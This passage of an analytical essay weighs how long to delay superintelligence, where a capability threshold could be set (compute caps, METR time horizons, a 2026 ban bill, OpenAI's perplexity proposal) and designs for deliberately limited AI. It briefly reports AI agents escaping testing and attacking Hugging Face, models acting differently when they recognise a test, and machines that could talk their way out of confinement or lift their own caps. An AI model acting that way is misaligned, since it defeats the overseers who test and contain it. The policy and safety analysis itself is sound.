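Here p is the chance of extinction if people build superintelligence now, p′ is the chance if they wait a year, and d is the share of people who die in that year. The factor (1 − p′) accounts for people who die during the wait but would have died in the later catastrophe anyway. If p′ is 10%, waiting has to cut the risk by more than 0.66 percentage points.

For each year of delay, safety research would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to save as many lives as the delay loses. By this count, very long delays are justified only if the danger is great. If the chance of extinction is 10%, even a delay that removed all of it could last at most about fourteen years before it lost more lives than it saved. At 3%, the limit is about four years.

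*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a delay that could last decades. On these assumptions, a twenty-year delay would lead to 1.2 billion deaths, nearly 15% of everyone alive. The paper cites both the claim that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction and the more common estimate that the risk of extinction is around 10%. If the first claim is right, a twenty-year delay could easily be worth it, but if the risk is around 10%, the delay would need some justification beyond the lives of people now living.

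The assumption that superintelligence would end most deaths could also be wrong. If it has only a 50% chance of doing so, a year's delay loses 30 million lives in expectation, and cutting the risk by about 0.37 percentage points is enough to justify it. At 10%, about 0.07 points is enough. The required cut is larger if the delay might not work. If a one-year pause has only a one in ten chance of making AI safer, it has to cut the risk by more than 7 points when it works.

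Waiting is also much riskier for some people than for others. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 0.1% chance of dying within the year, while an 80-year-old has about a 5% chance. If both care only about their own survival, the 80-year-old should accept a much more dangerous machine. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish people should accept even greater risks.

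### Bostrom's case for a short wait

By 2026 Bostrom was much less keen on long delays. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He replies to the warning that everyone dies if anyone builds it by saying that everyone also dies if nobody does. He considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

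He first compares building superintelligence now with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Building it now would then lengthen the average life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence would only raise people's remaining years from 40 to 60, x would have to be below 33%.

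The 97% figure is a serious problem for Bess, whose rule comes close to never. It says much less about whether to wait a few years, because a patient who prefers surgery to certain death may still want to wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom therefore adds a model in which safety research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year. The best time to wait is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

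Here p₀ is the risk today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, and m₁ is the much lower rate afterwards. If the formula gives a negative number, it is best not to wait. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about eight months, after which people would go ahead with a risk of nearly 19%.

This answer depends heavily on the assumed death rate, m₀. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, because people have 40 years left on average. But 2.5% of 8.2 billion is 205 million deaths a year, more than three times both the real number and the number implied by his own figure of 170,000 a day. Most people alive today will die decades from now. For an initial risk of 20%, the table compares the waits given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with those the same formula gives if 0.73% of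 people die each year.

| How much the risk falls each year | Best wait if 2.5% of people die each year | Best wait if 0.73% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none |
| 10% | 8 months | 11.7 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

In the second row, the wait grows from months to 11.7 years, and the risk that people should finally accept falls from nearly 19% to about 6%. The right wait is probably somewhat shorter, because people now alive will age and their death rate will rise. Even so, a reader who accepts all of Bostrom's values could reasonably want a much longer delay than he suggests.

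In both versions of the model, it is best not to wait if research is very slow. A 20% risk that shrinks by a hundredth of its value each year drops by only 0.2 percentage points in the first year, which doesn't make up for the deaths during the wait. A short wait is enough if research is very fast, and the best wait is longest at speeds in between.

Better medicine would also mean fewer deaths while people wait for superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that deaths from ageing will fall by 90% within five years even without it. A fifty-year wait would then involve about as many of these deaths as a ten-year wait would at the current rate. Some readers who discussed *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online thought he should have given this possibility more weight. Others objected that he left out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls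 the machines. If such fates are likely enough, people have another reason to wait, but only if they use the time to prevent them.

### When future generations count

Extinction would also prevent every future generation from living, whereas a delay would only make the next few wait for the benefits. If someone counts the next nine generations as well as the present one, all of equal size, the loss from extinction is ten times as large, while the extra deaths during a year's delay stay the same. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.07 percentage points is then enough to justify the year's delay.

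Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, takes this much further. He estimates that our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars and supposes that each could support ten billion people. Every second of delay in settling them then loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction still matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A year's delay loses only about a billionth of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years.

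Taken literally, this means that almost any reduction in risk justifies a year's delay. But the delay would have to reduce the total risk, not just the risk from AI. Toby Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance of extinction from engineered disease over a century, or about 0.03 percentage points a year. If superintelligence would remove that danger, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than 0.03 points. That is still less than a twentieth of 0.7.

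The two papers give very different advice, mainly because they count different people's interests. Häggström finds it striking that Bostrom, who had done so much to draw attention to future generations, now left them out. Bostrom told critics that he wouldn't endorse the narrower view all things considered, but that it could be part of a better one. He also noted that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now.

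That seems true, but it doesn't follow that people would be content for humanity to end with them. Most people want their grandchildren to outlive them, and many hope that their language, their religion or their town will carry on. People can therefore think extinction would be worse than 8.2 billion ordinary deaths without counting those who might one day live in distant galaxies.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient chooses surgery for herself, but a company that launched a superintelligence would be making that kind of choice for everyone. He admits that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority. This argument for delay doesn't depend on the exact size of the risk.

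### When to pause

These calculations all assume that delay makes machines safer, and how much safer depends on how productive safety research is. Gan models the period between the first AI system that can fully automate programming and one that outdoes the best human experts at nearly everything. In the model, a company developing at full speed covers this period in 18 months, and the result is catastrophe 75% of the time. If the company instead first puts all its computing power into safety research, and only then follows the full-speed development path, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Its computing power has grown by then, so development needs a smaller share and the rest goes to safety research. No stage arrives more than a year later than it would have at full speed.

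A 67-point cut would easily justify a year's delay on any of the counts above. But the 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgement, not a measurement, and much of what Gan assumes about safety research is also judgement. If that research is less than 57% as productive as in the main scenario, no policy can keep the danger below Gan's monthly ceiling without taking longer.

Bostrom thinks research will be most productive just after someone has built a human-level system and before anyone releases it, because researchers can then study the real thing. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that. He advises moving quickly towards human-level AI and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. Pausing too early could use up people's willingness to pause when it mattered.

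This is almost the reverse of Bess's proposal, since people would build the dangerous machine first and become cautious afterwards. It would work only if they could keep an unreleased system under control while they studied it. Bostrom's own earlier arguments about machines that talk their way out of confinement cast doubt on this, as does the escape of OpenAI's agents during testing. Stopping below the human level avoids that danger, but limits researchers to what they can learn from weaker systems.

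## Where the dangerous threshold lies

Anyone who wants people to stop short of dangerous machines has to say where the danger starts. The argument examined here holds that nobody should yet build a system above a certain level of ability, the *dangerous threshold*. Michael Bess puts it at the human level, but a machine can be far above people at one kind of thinking and below them at another.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to the Chinese technology news site QbitAI. The best score was about 5% when the research group Epoch AI launched the test in July 2025. The ARC Prize Foundation also tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, in which the player must work out the rules of small game-like environments. People can solve all of these environments, while Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's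 standard set-up.

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 was 0.5%, and Astra has since scored 99.9%, so an ability that machines lack may not stay missing for long. The result also depends on the software around the model. The foundation tested Astra in two set-ups on the same day, and Astra got that score in the one using features that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task. A law banning every model that scored above 80% would have covered Astra in that set-up but not in the other.

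In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues for keeping the most capable kinds of AI off limits. He objects that "human-level AI" doesn't specify which humans or which abilities, so he needs a better definition. A limit that applied as soon as machines matched people at one skill would have banned the pocket calculator, while a limit that applied only once they matched people at everything would allow a machine that could outwit every general and hacker but lacked some harmless skill. A useful threshold has to be based on the abilities that make a machine dangerous.

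### Measuring machines by the length of a task

METR, the non-profit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, tries to put a model's abilities on a single scale. It estimates how long a range of tasks, mostly in software, take skilled people, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This is the model's 50% time horizon. The curve that METR fits to the results has roughly this form:

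P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person time t. The horizon h is the value of t at which P is one half, and k measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's figures were 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart that May, with a figure of "at least 16 hours". METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

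A model can become too good for the test to measure accurately. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model completes 80% of them, so its odds of success are four to one. The horizon is the length at which the odds fall to one to one, and METR would have to guess how quickly they fall on longer tasks, which it doesn't have. If the odds halve each time the length doubles (k = 1), the horizon is 64 hours. If they halve each time the length quadruples (k = ½), it is 256 hours. Longer tasks would solve this, but they are expensive to make because someone has to find out how long they take a person.

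Even an accurate time horizon wouldn't show where to stop. A model that can do two days of programming by itself may be harmless, and a 50% success rate means different things in different jobs. It is too low for an accountant, but it can be enough for a hacker who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre combines three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He uses "AGI", which normally stands for artificial general intelligence, for a system that has all three at or above the level of the most capable people. He thinks people are so effective because they combine these properties, and that machines that did the same could replace them altogether.

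A system with only one or two of the properties falls outside the definition. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is highly competent but narrow, and it has no plans of its own. A self-driving car acts independently but can only drive. A chatbot that only answers questions, on any subject, is general and often very competent but has little autonomy. The definition is more precise than Bess's rule, which treats autonomy as something a machine either has or lacks. It also explains why chess programs have caused little alarm, though they have played far better than any person for decades.

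Aguirre's definition of AGI misses some dangerous machines. Benjamin Kuipers gives the example of a system that controls nuclear weapons but is neither general nor clever. Another would be a narrow program that designed viruses for whoever asked. Aguirre does account for such systems elsewhere, by proposing regulation that gets stricter as the risk rises.

Autonomy is also much easier to add than the other two properties. Engineers can turn a chatbot into an agent by giving it tools and a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that autonomy was lagging, but that the big companies were putting vast resources into it and had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A company that stays below the threshold only because its model lacks autonomy could therefore cross it with little work.

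Deciding how much of each property is too much is also difficult. Suppose inspectors scored each one out of ten and banned any system with more than eight on all three. A system scoring 10, 10 and 7 would be legal, while one scoring 8.1 on all three would be banned, though the legal one might well be more dangerous. Aguirre instead wants developers of systems high in all three to face strict liability, which means they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Courts could then decide hard cases one at a time, as they do with dangerous animals. Liability works only if the courts survive the accident, so he also wants hard caps on computing power.

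### Lists of dangerous abilities

AI companies mostly base their own thresholds on particular abilities. OpenAI's safety framework has two levels for hacking and several other dangers. Roughly, a model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could create entirely new ones. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could help people make novel chemical or biological weapons.

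These lists can catch a narrow system that Aguirre's definition misses, such as one that designs viruses. The abilities they list are also easier to test for, at least in principle. Examiners can ask a model to break into a practice network and see whether it succeeds, but they have no test for human-level general intelligence.

When a model has crossed one of these thresholds, its developer has usually added safeguards or restricted access and gone ahead. In February 2026, OpenAI launched the first model it treated as High for hacking, a rating it applied as a precaution. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and it began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the full abilities. The framework is meant to work this way, since even its top level calls for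 safeguards rather than for abandoning the model, but this will alarm anyone who expects a threshold to be a stopping point.

Anthropic drew a fine distinction in June 2026 when it said that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Companies generally make these judgements about their own products, so they have a larger financial stake in the conclusion than an outsider would, although an outsider might reach the same one.

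AI companies have sometimes placed real restrictions on their own work, but these only delay stronger models by weeks. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". At the end of November, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

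Another problem with a threshold based on abilities is that examiners usually discover an ability only after training has produced it. By then the company has the dangerous model, and someone could steal it. Tests can also miss abilities. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much can depend on the surrounding software, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. A model's failure at a dangerous task doesn't prove that it can't do the task, because the examiners may not have found the right way to ask.

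### Limits on training compute

A limit on training compute avoids this timing problem, because a company can calculate before a training run how many operations it will need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a compute threshold as the amount of computing power above which a violation of an agreement becomes possible. A rule can set the threshold as a total number of operations, measured in FLOP, or as a speed, measured in FLOP per second.

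The proposals in the table differ by a factor of a thousand. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, one of the largest published estimates for any model. Companies have probably used more since then, but they rarely publish the numbers. The chips are the ones from the earlier example, which perform 10¹⁵ operations a second.

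| Training compute | Source | What happens above the line | Chips needed to reach it in 100 days | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft treaty of 2025 | Nobody may train the model | about 116 | 1/500 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Development stops until federal rules are in force | about 1,160 | 1/50 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | U.S. Congress, Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 | The government evaluates the system | about 11,600 | 1/5 |
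| 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre | Nobody may train the model | about 116,000 | 2 times |

The bill would let companies train models of any size, including those above the 10²⁶ line. Its purpose is to give Congress test results on which to base its oversight. The responsible cabinet secretary could also propose a new definition of an advanced system, which could change the 10²⁶ figure.

Either of the two lowest figures would rule out another training run on the scale of GPT-4, which came out in 2023 and which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Of the three limits in the table that would stop training, only 10²⁷ would allow a run as large as Grok 4's. The advocates of these limits evidently disagree about whether companies have already gone too far or are just about to.

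No one can calculate how dangerous a model is from the number of operations used to train it. Training compute is at best a rough guide to ability, and better methods keep getting more ability out of the same number of operations. Compute also doesn't show what a model was trained to do. A huge model that only forecasts the weather could exceed the limit, while AlphaFold, despite its ability, needed far less than 10²⁴ FLOP. A small model trained on virus genomes might be worth worrying about, but it would fall below every limit in the table.

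A limit on training also doesn't restrict how people use a model afterwards. A company could keep to the limit and then run a million copies, or let one copy work on a problem for a month. Aguirre therefore wants to cap the computing power for running models as well as for training them, so that they can't operate too quickly.

People who disagree about whether training compute should be limited to 10²⁵ operations can still agree that 3 × 10²⁵ exceeds that limit, which is the great advantage of using a number. Governments often accept a crude measure because it is easy to enforce. A minimum driving age, for example, is a poor measure of whether a particular teenager will drive well, but a police officer can check it at the roadside.

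### A limit in law

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would put a threshold into American law by permanently banning superintelligence and temporarily halting work on the most advanced systems below it.

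The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described the banned machines in two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release on the bill's introduction, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance "across most domains".

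A machine exactly as capable as a person fits the summary's description but not the release's. Prosecutors could also make a fair case that the summary covers Astra, since mathematics, programming and translation already look like a broad range of tasks. The release's later wording is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence, but nobody has an agreed list of domains, so a lawyer could count mathematics as one domain or split it into fifty.

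Both descriptions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the American government. This criterion captures what people fear, but no one could safely test for it. Whether a system met it would also depend as much on the world as on the system, since a machine needs physical means and helpers to carry out such a plan, as RAND's study of extinction suggests. A legal model might therefore become illegal, without any change to the model, because someone else invented a better robot.

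HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong news report, says the draft bill also bans systems that show warning signs of superintelligence, such as evading shutdown, making unauthorised cyberattacks, helping to design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and recursive self-improvement. If the bill is that broad, it may ban some existing models, given what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, and it probably wouldn't prohibit the weaker ones.

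The bill uses computing power to set the threshold for its temporary pause. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and calls this a hard ceiling. The ceiling would last only until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a process for reviewing models. Larger systems could then go ahead with the department's approval, as long as they weren't superintelligent. The department could also order a dangerous system to be taken offline, changed or disabled. It would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which implies that somebody might build one before anyone noticed what it was.

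Company decision-makers and people outside companies could go to prison for up to 20 years for recklessly breaking the law, according to Tom's Guide. Sanders and Casar compare these prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. HK01 reports that other employees could be barred from the industry for ten years. A company could be forced to dissolve and stop doing business for good, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The sponsors call this the "corporate death penalty".

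Penalties like these make vague wording a bigger problem, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids. An engineer can calculate whether a training run will exceed 10²⁵ operations, but can't easily predict whether the result will exceed human performance in most domains. Landes says the bill still needs a legally defensible definition. The sponsors could make prison depend on the operation count alone and let the department use the broader definition to order a company to stop before anyone had committed a crime.

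The bill was unlikely to pass when the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported on it in September. Republicans controlled Congress, and President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. The report also noted that some current employees of AI companies supported the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

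The Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, who backs the bill, urged her party to make a pause its priority on the first day of the new Congress. The bill (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) was still in committee that month. If both chambers don't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump could still veto it, and some Democrats may not vote for its 20-year sentences.

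### How much smarter than people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit. The company's statement *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". It doesn't say how far above people a system may go, or where the first limit would be.

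Its two principles are that limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people should change over time, and that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. In a post reproduced by NDTV Profit, Altman said the limits could rise as people became more confident in safety measures and as human abilities grew. He called it "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

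OpenAI's reason is that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. Suppose an aligned machine runs a country's economy in ways no one can follow. People might be delighted with the results but unable to tell whether a decision was a mistake, so they would be in charge only in name. Aguirre likewise thinks that many of the dangers would remain even if alignment were solved. If they are right, solving alignment would not be enough to justify removing every limit.

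OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on *perplexity*, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the word (or piece of a word) that came next, and n is the number of words. If the model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means that its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its progress on it.

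Perplexity has a clear advantage over training compute because it falls when a better training method helps a model predict text, even if the number of operations stays the same. Examiners would have to test each model on text it had never seen, since a model that had memorised the text would predict it almost perfectly. They would also have to use the same text for every company, because a legal contract is easier to predict than a poem.

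Perplexity is much less suitable for comparing machines with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models predicted text better than people did. Those models were still very bad at most jobs, so a system's lead over people in perplexity doesn't show how far ahead it is at anything that matters. Later training can also make a model much better at carrying out plans, which is the ability that could be dangerous, without making it any better at predicting text.

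For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the test of readiness to focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. It says models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. This seems a sensible place to start, because a company that can't tell what its present model is doing has a poor case for building a stronger one, wherever the dangerous threshold turns out to be.

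In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's statement, the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point, because a company could accept both principles today without changing any of its plans. But a rising limit still constrains a company if someone else decides when to raise it. Drug companies can develop any medicine they like, yet regulators stop many drugs from reaching patients because the evidence isn't good enough. OpenAI's proposal would need a numerical limit and an independent judge to work like that.

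Altman and Brockman had already supported a threshold in 2023, when they and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that companies should be free to develop models below a "significant capability threshold" without regulation, as The Decoder reported. They warned against applying the same standards to technology "far below this bar". They didn't put a number on the threshold either. The new statement says that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but it sets limits on the assumption that somebody will build it. Bess would have OpenAI stop before building it.

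## Building machines that think only in limited ways

People will accept a limit on machine intelligence more readily if machines below it can still do useful work. Michael Bess's proposal therefore needs *primitive thinking*, meaning machine thinking that engineers deliberately keep narrow, slow, ill-informed or without plans of its own to keep it below the dangerous threshold. Engineers could limit a machine to human speed and memory, build it to react without planning, give it no goals, or keep dangerous facts out of its training.

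### Holding a machine to human limits

Video-game designers often make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot, because a program with perfect aim is no fun to play against. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed making machines safer in a similar way, through *artificial stupidity*, which means deliberately limiting a machine to human performance at a task. They wanted a machine that could still attempt any task but was no more capable than an average person.

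One estimate of the brain's storage capacity is based on about 100 billion neurons with an assumed 5,000 connections each, which makes 5 × 10¹⁴ connections. At one bit per connection, the brain would store at most 10¹⁵ bits, or 125,000 gigabytes. The figure is rough because nobody knows exactly how connections store information.

They set a far lower cap for a machine. They call more than 10 "Gb" unsafe, because the compressed text of English Wikipedia came to about 12, and a machine that held it could draw on all human knowledge. They would prefer about 10⁷ bits, which they mistake for Alan Turing's estimate of what a machine needs to pass as a person in a typed conversation. Turing thought passing might take up to 10⁹ bits. He gave 10⁷ as the size of a memory that engineers could already build in 1950.

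"Gb" could mean gigabytes or gigabits, which are eight times smaller. The comparison with Wikipedia suggests gigabytes. But Trazzi and Yampolskiy say that storing a brain's worth of data would cost $50,000 at five cents per "Gb", which is right only if they mean gigabits. At five cents per gigabyte, it would cost about $6,250.

An AI model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 4 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in 4 bits. A cap of 10 gigabytes leaves room for the model and half of that Wikipedia. If the cap means 10 gigabits, or 1.25 gigabytes, the largest model that fits has 2.5 billion parameters.

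In May 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an 8-billion-parameter model and reported that it scored 76% on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The exam is open only to strong secondary-school students, most of whom answer fewer than half the questions correctly. Compressing the model to 4 gigabytes would probably reduce its accuracy somewhat, but models of that size in 2026 are presumably at least as good. A 10-gigabyte cap therefore doesn't limit a machine to average human ability in mathematics. The cap might still keep out the most dangerous systems, since small models store fewer facts and do worse at long tasks, but access to Wikipedia is a poor test of danger because anyone with a phone has it.

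A cap on speed has the same problem. Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that the brain performs at most 10¹⁷ operations a second. They also quote Hans Moravec as saying that 100 million instructions a second would be enough to replicate everything the brain does, but this looks like a slip, because his published figure was 10¹⁴, a million times higher. Even 10¹⁴ would be a generous cap. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each word or piece of a word it writes, so an 8-billion-parameter model running at 10¹⁴ operations a second could write over 4,000 words a second. Trazzi and Yampolskiy accept that counting operations isn't enough, since a machine could use them much more efficiently than a brain does.

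They also want to slow down the machine's thinking directly. People take up to a tenth of a second to process a complicated image, so the machine should wait too. Its decisions should follow Hick's law, which describes how long people take to choose:

T = a + b × H

In Hick's law, T = a + bH, T is the time taken to choose, a and b are constants, and H is the uncertainty of the choice in bits. With n equally likely options, H is log₂ n, so each doubling of the number of options adds the same delay. The law was not meant for machines. If b is 0.15 seconds, it predicts that choosing among a million options takes only about three seconds longer than responding to a single option, but no person could compare a million options in that time.

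The proposed cap on working memory is much stricter. People can keep only about seven things in mind at once, so the machine would get only two or three pointers to items in its long-term store. This would really limit the machine, but today's language models use thousands of earlier words to predict the next one, so they would probably stop working under such a cap.

These caps help only if the machine can't remove them. Trazzi and Yampolskiy therefore want to ban it from rewriting its own code, perhaps by encrypting the code, and to stop it from buying computing power online. They say it couldn't talk people into lifting the ban because it would be no more intelligent than a person. This is unconvincing, because swindlers of ordinary intelligence often talk people into harmful things.

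### Giving a machine human biases

Trazzi and Yampolskiy list 14 human biases that could make a machine safer. Status quo bias would make it prefer actions that change nothing. Functional fixedness, the habit of seeing only the usual use of an object, would discourage it from hacking. The spotlight effect, which makes people overestimate how many others are watching them, would make the machine behave well even with little supervision. The planning fallacy, which makes people underestimate how long a project will take, would disrupt any plan it made to take over.

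Some of these biases could easily backfire. The planning fallacy leads people to start too many ambitious projects, not to give up on them, so a machine that underestimated the difficulty of a takeover might be more likely to attempt one. Confirmation bias is supposed to strengthen the machine's belief that it should help people, but it would strengthen a bad belief just as well. The bandwagon effect would give the machine the values of its group, which would be dangerous if the group were made up of other agents attacking a company. Trazzi and Yampolskiy do say that engineers should add biases with caution, because some lead to irrational behavior.

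They admit four limitations:

- The design assumes that the first human-level AI will imitate the brain with neural networks.
- Preventing self-improvement may be very hard, and may conflict with letting people correct the machine.
- A machine under such heavy limits may not be able to have general intelligence at all.
- Nobody could use the design to build a safe superintelligence.

The last limitation hardly matters to someone who doesn't want a superintelligence yet. The third is much more serious, because a cap loose enough to keep the machine useful may also leave it superhuman at some things. Engineers would also need to know what the human limits are, but Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2020) wrote in *Artificial Stupidity* that no standardised data on them was available.

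### Robots that only react

A much older way to keep machines simple is to build them more like insects. In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks and his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built robots that moved around without a plan or a detailed model of the world. Their control systems had layers: the lowest kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places it could see. All the layers ran at once, and a higher one could override the one below. If a higher layer failed, the robot lost that layer's skill but still avoided obstacles.

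One of these robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from people's offices. As Brooks explained in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), no part of it contained a plan for this. One part drove it towards tables, and another turned it to face anything that looked like a can. The arm reached out whenever the robot stood still, and the hand closed whenever something came between its fingers. Herbert would also take a can that someone handed to it, though nobody had programmed it to do so.

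This sort of design works well for jobs in which the robot can sense everything it needs to know. The early Roomba vacuum cleaners, from a company Brooks co-founded, cleaned floors with similarly simple rules. A reactive robot is also unlikely to resist its owner for the reasons Steve Omohundro gave, because it can't foresee that someone will switch it off. It might still move away from a hand reaching for the switch, but only because it senses an obstacle.

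A robot that only reacts to what it senses fails when a job depends on something it can't sense. A robot that goes out to buy milk has to know there is a shop round the corner. The philosopher David Kirsh argued along these lines in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991) that many human activities need concepts as well as quick reactions. Robots like Herbert could therefore take over some cleaning and carrying, but they couldn't replace an AI system that writes software or reads scans.

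Kuipers's warning about giving crude machines terrible weapons also applies to reactive robots. But reactive robots can't find a new way to kill, so people can limit the danger by controlling what equipment the robots carry.

Limiting machines to "animal level" is less reassuring than limiting them to "insect level". Scrub jays often move their hidden food if another bird saw them hide it, which suggests some ability to plan around a rival. Engineers who copied the cleverer animals would be restoring the planning that Brooks left out.

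### Tools and services

Other proposals keep the machine's intelligence but remove its agency. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building *tool AI*. He compared it to Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to the driver but doesn't drive the car. An agent calculates which action would best achieve a goal and carries it out, while a tool makes the same calculation but only displays the action, its likely effects and the alternatives, so that a person can decide what to do.

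A tool that relies on its user to catch bad advice is only as safe as that user's judgement. A driver can see that a route leads into a lake, but a minister can't check a machine's 900-page economic plan nearly as well, and may sign it anyway.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed dividing work among many AI systems. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes separate AI services, each with a limited task, budget and deadline. One translates documents, another designs circuits, and others develop new services. No single system needs a lasting goal of its own; a translation service, for example, needs no goal beyond completing its current contract.

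The obvious danger is that simple parts can add up to a capable whole. Herbert collected cans even though that was not the goal of any single part. Suppose one service finds flaws in software, a second writes code and a third breaks large tasks into steps. A short program that passes the output of each one to the next could produce a system that breaks into computers, though each service on its own might pass every safety test. Drexler expected the services together to cover everything a general intelligence could do, so he wasn't proposing to keep machines weak. Anyone who relies on services to stay below a threshold would have to test the combinations as well as the parts, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Even if no service appears twice, 100 services make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

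### Scientist AI

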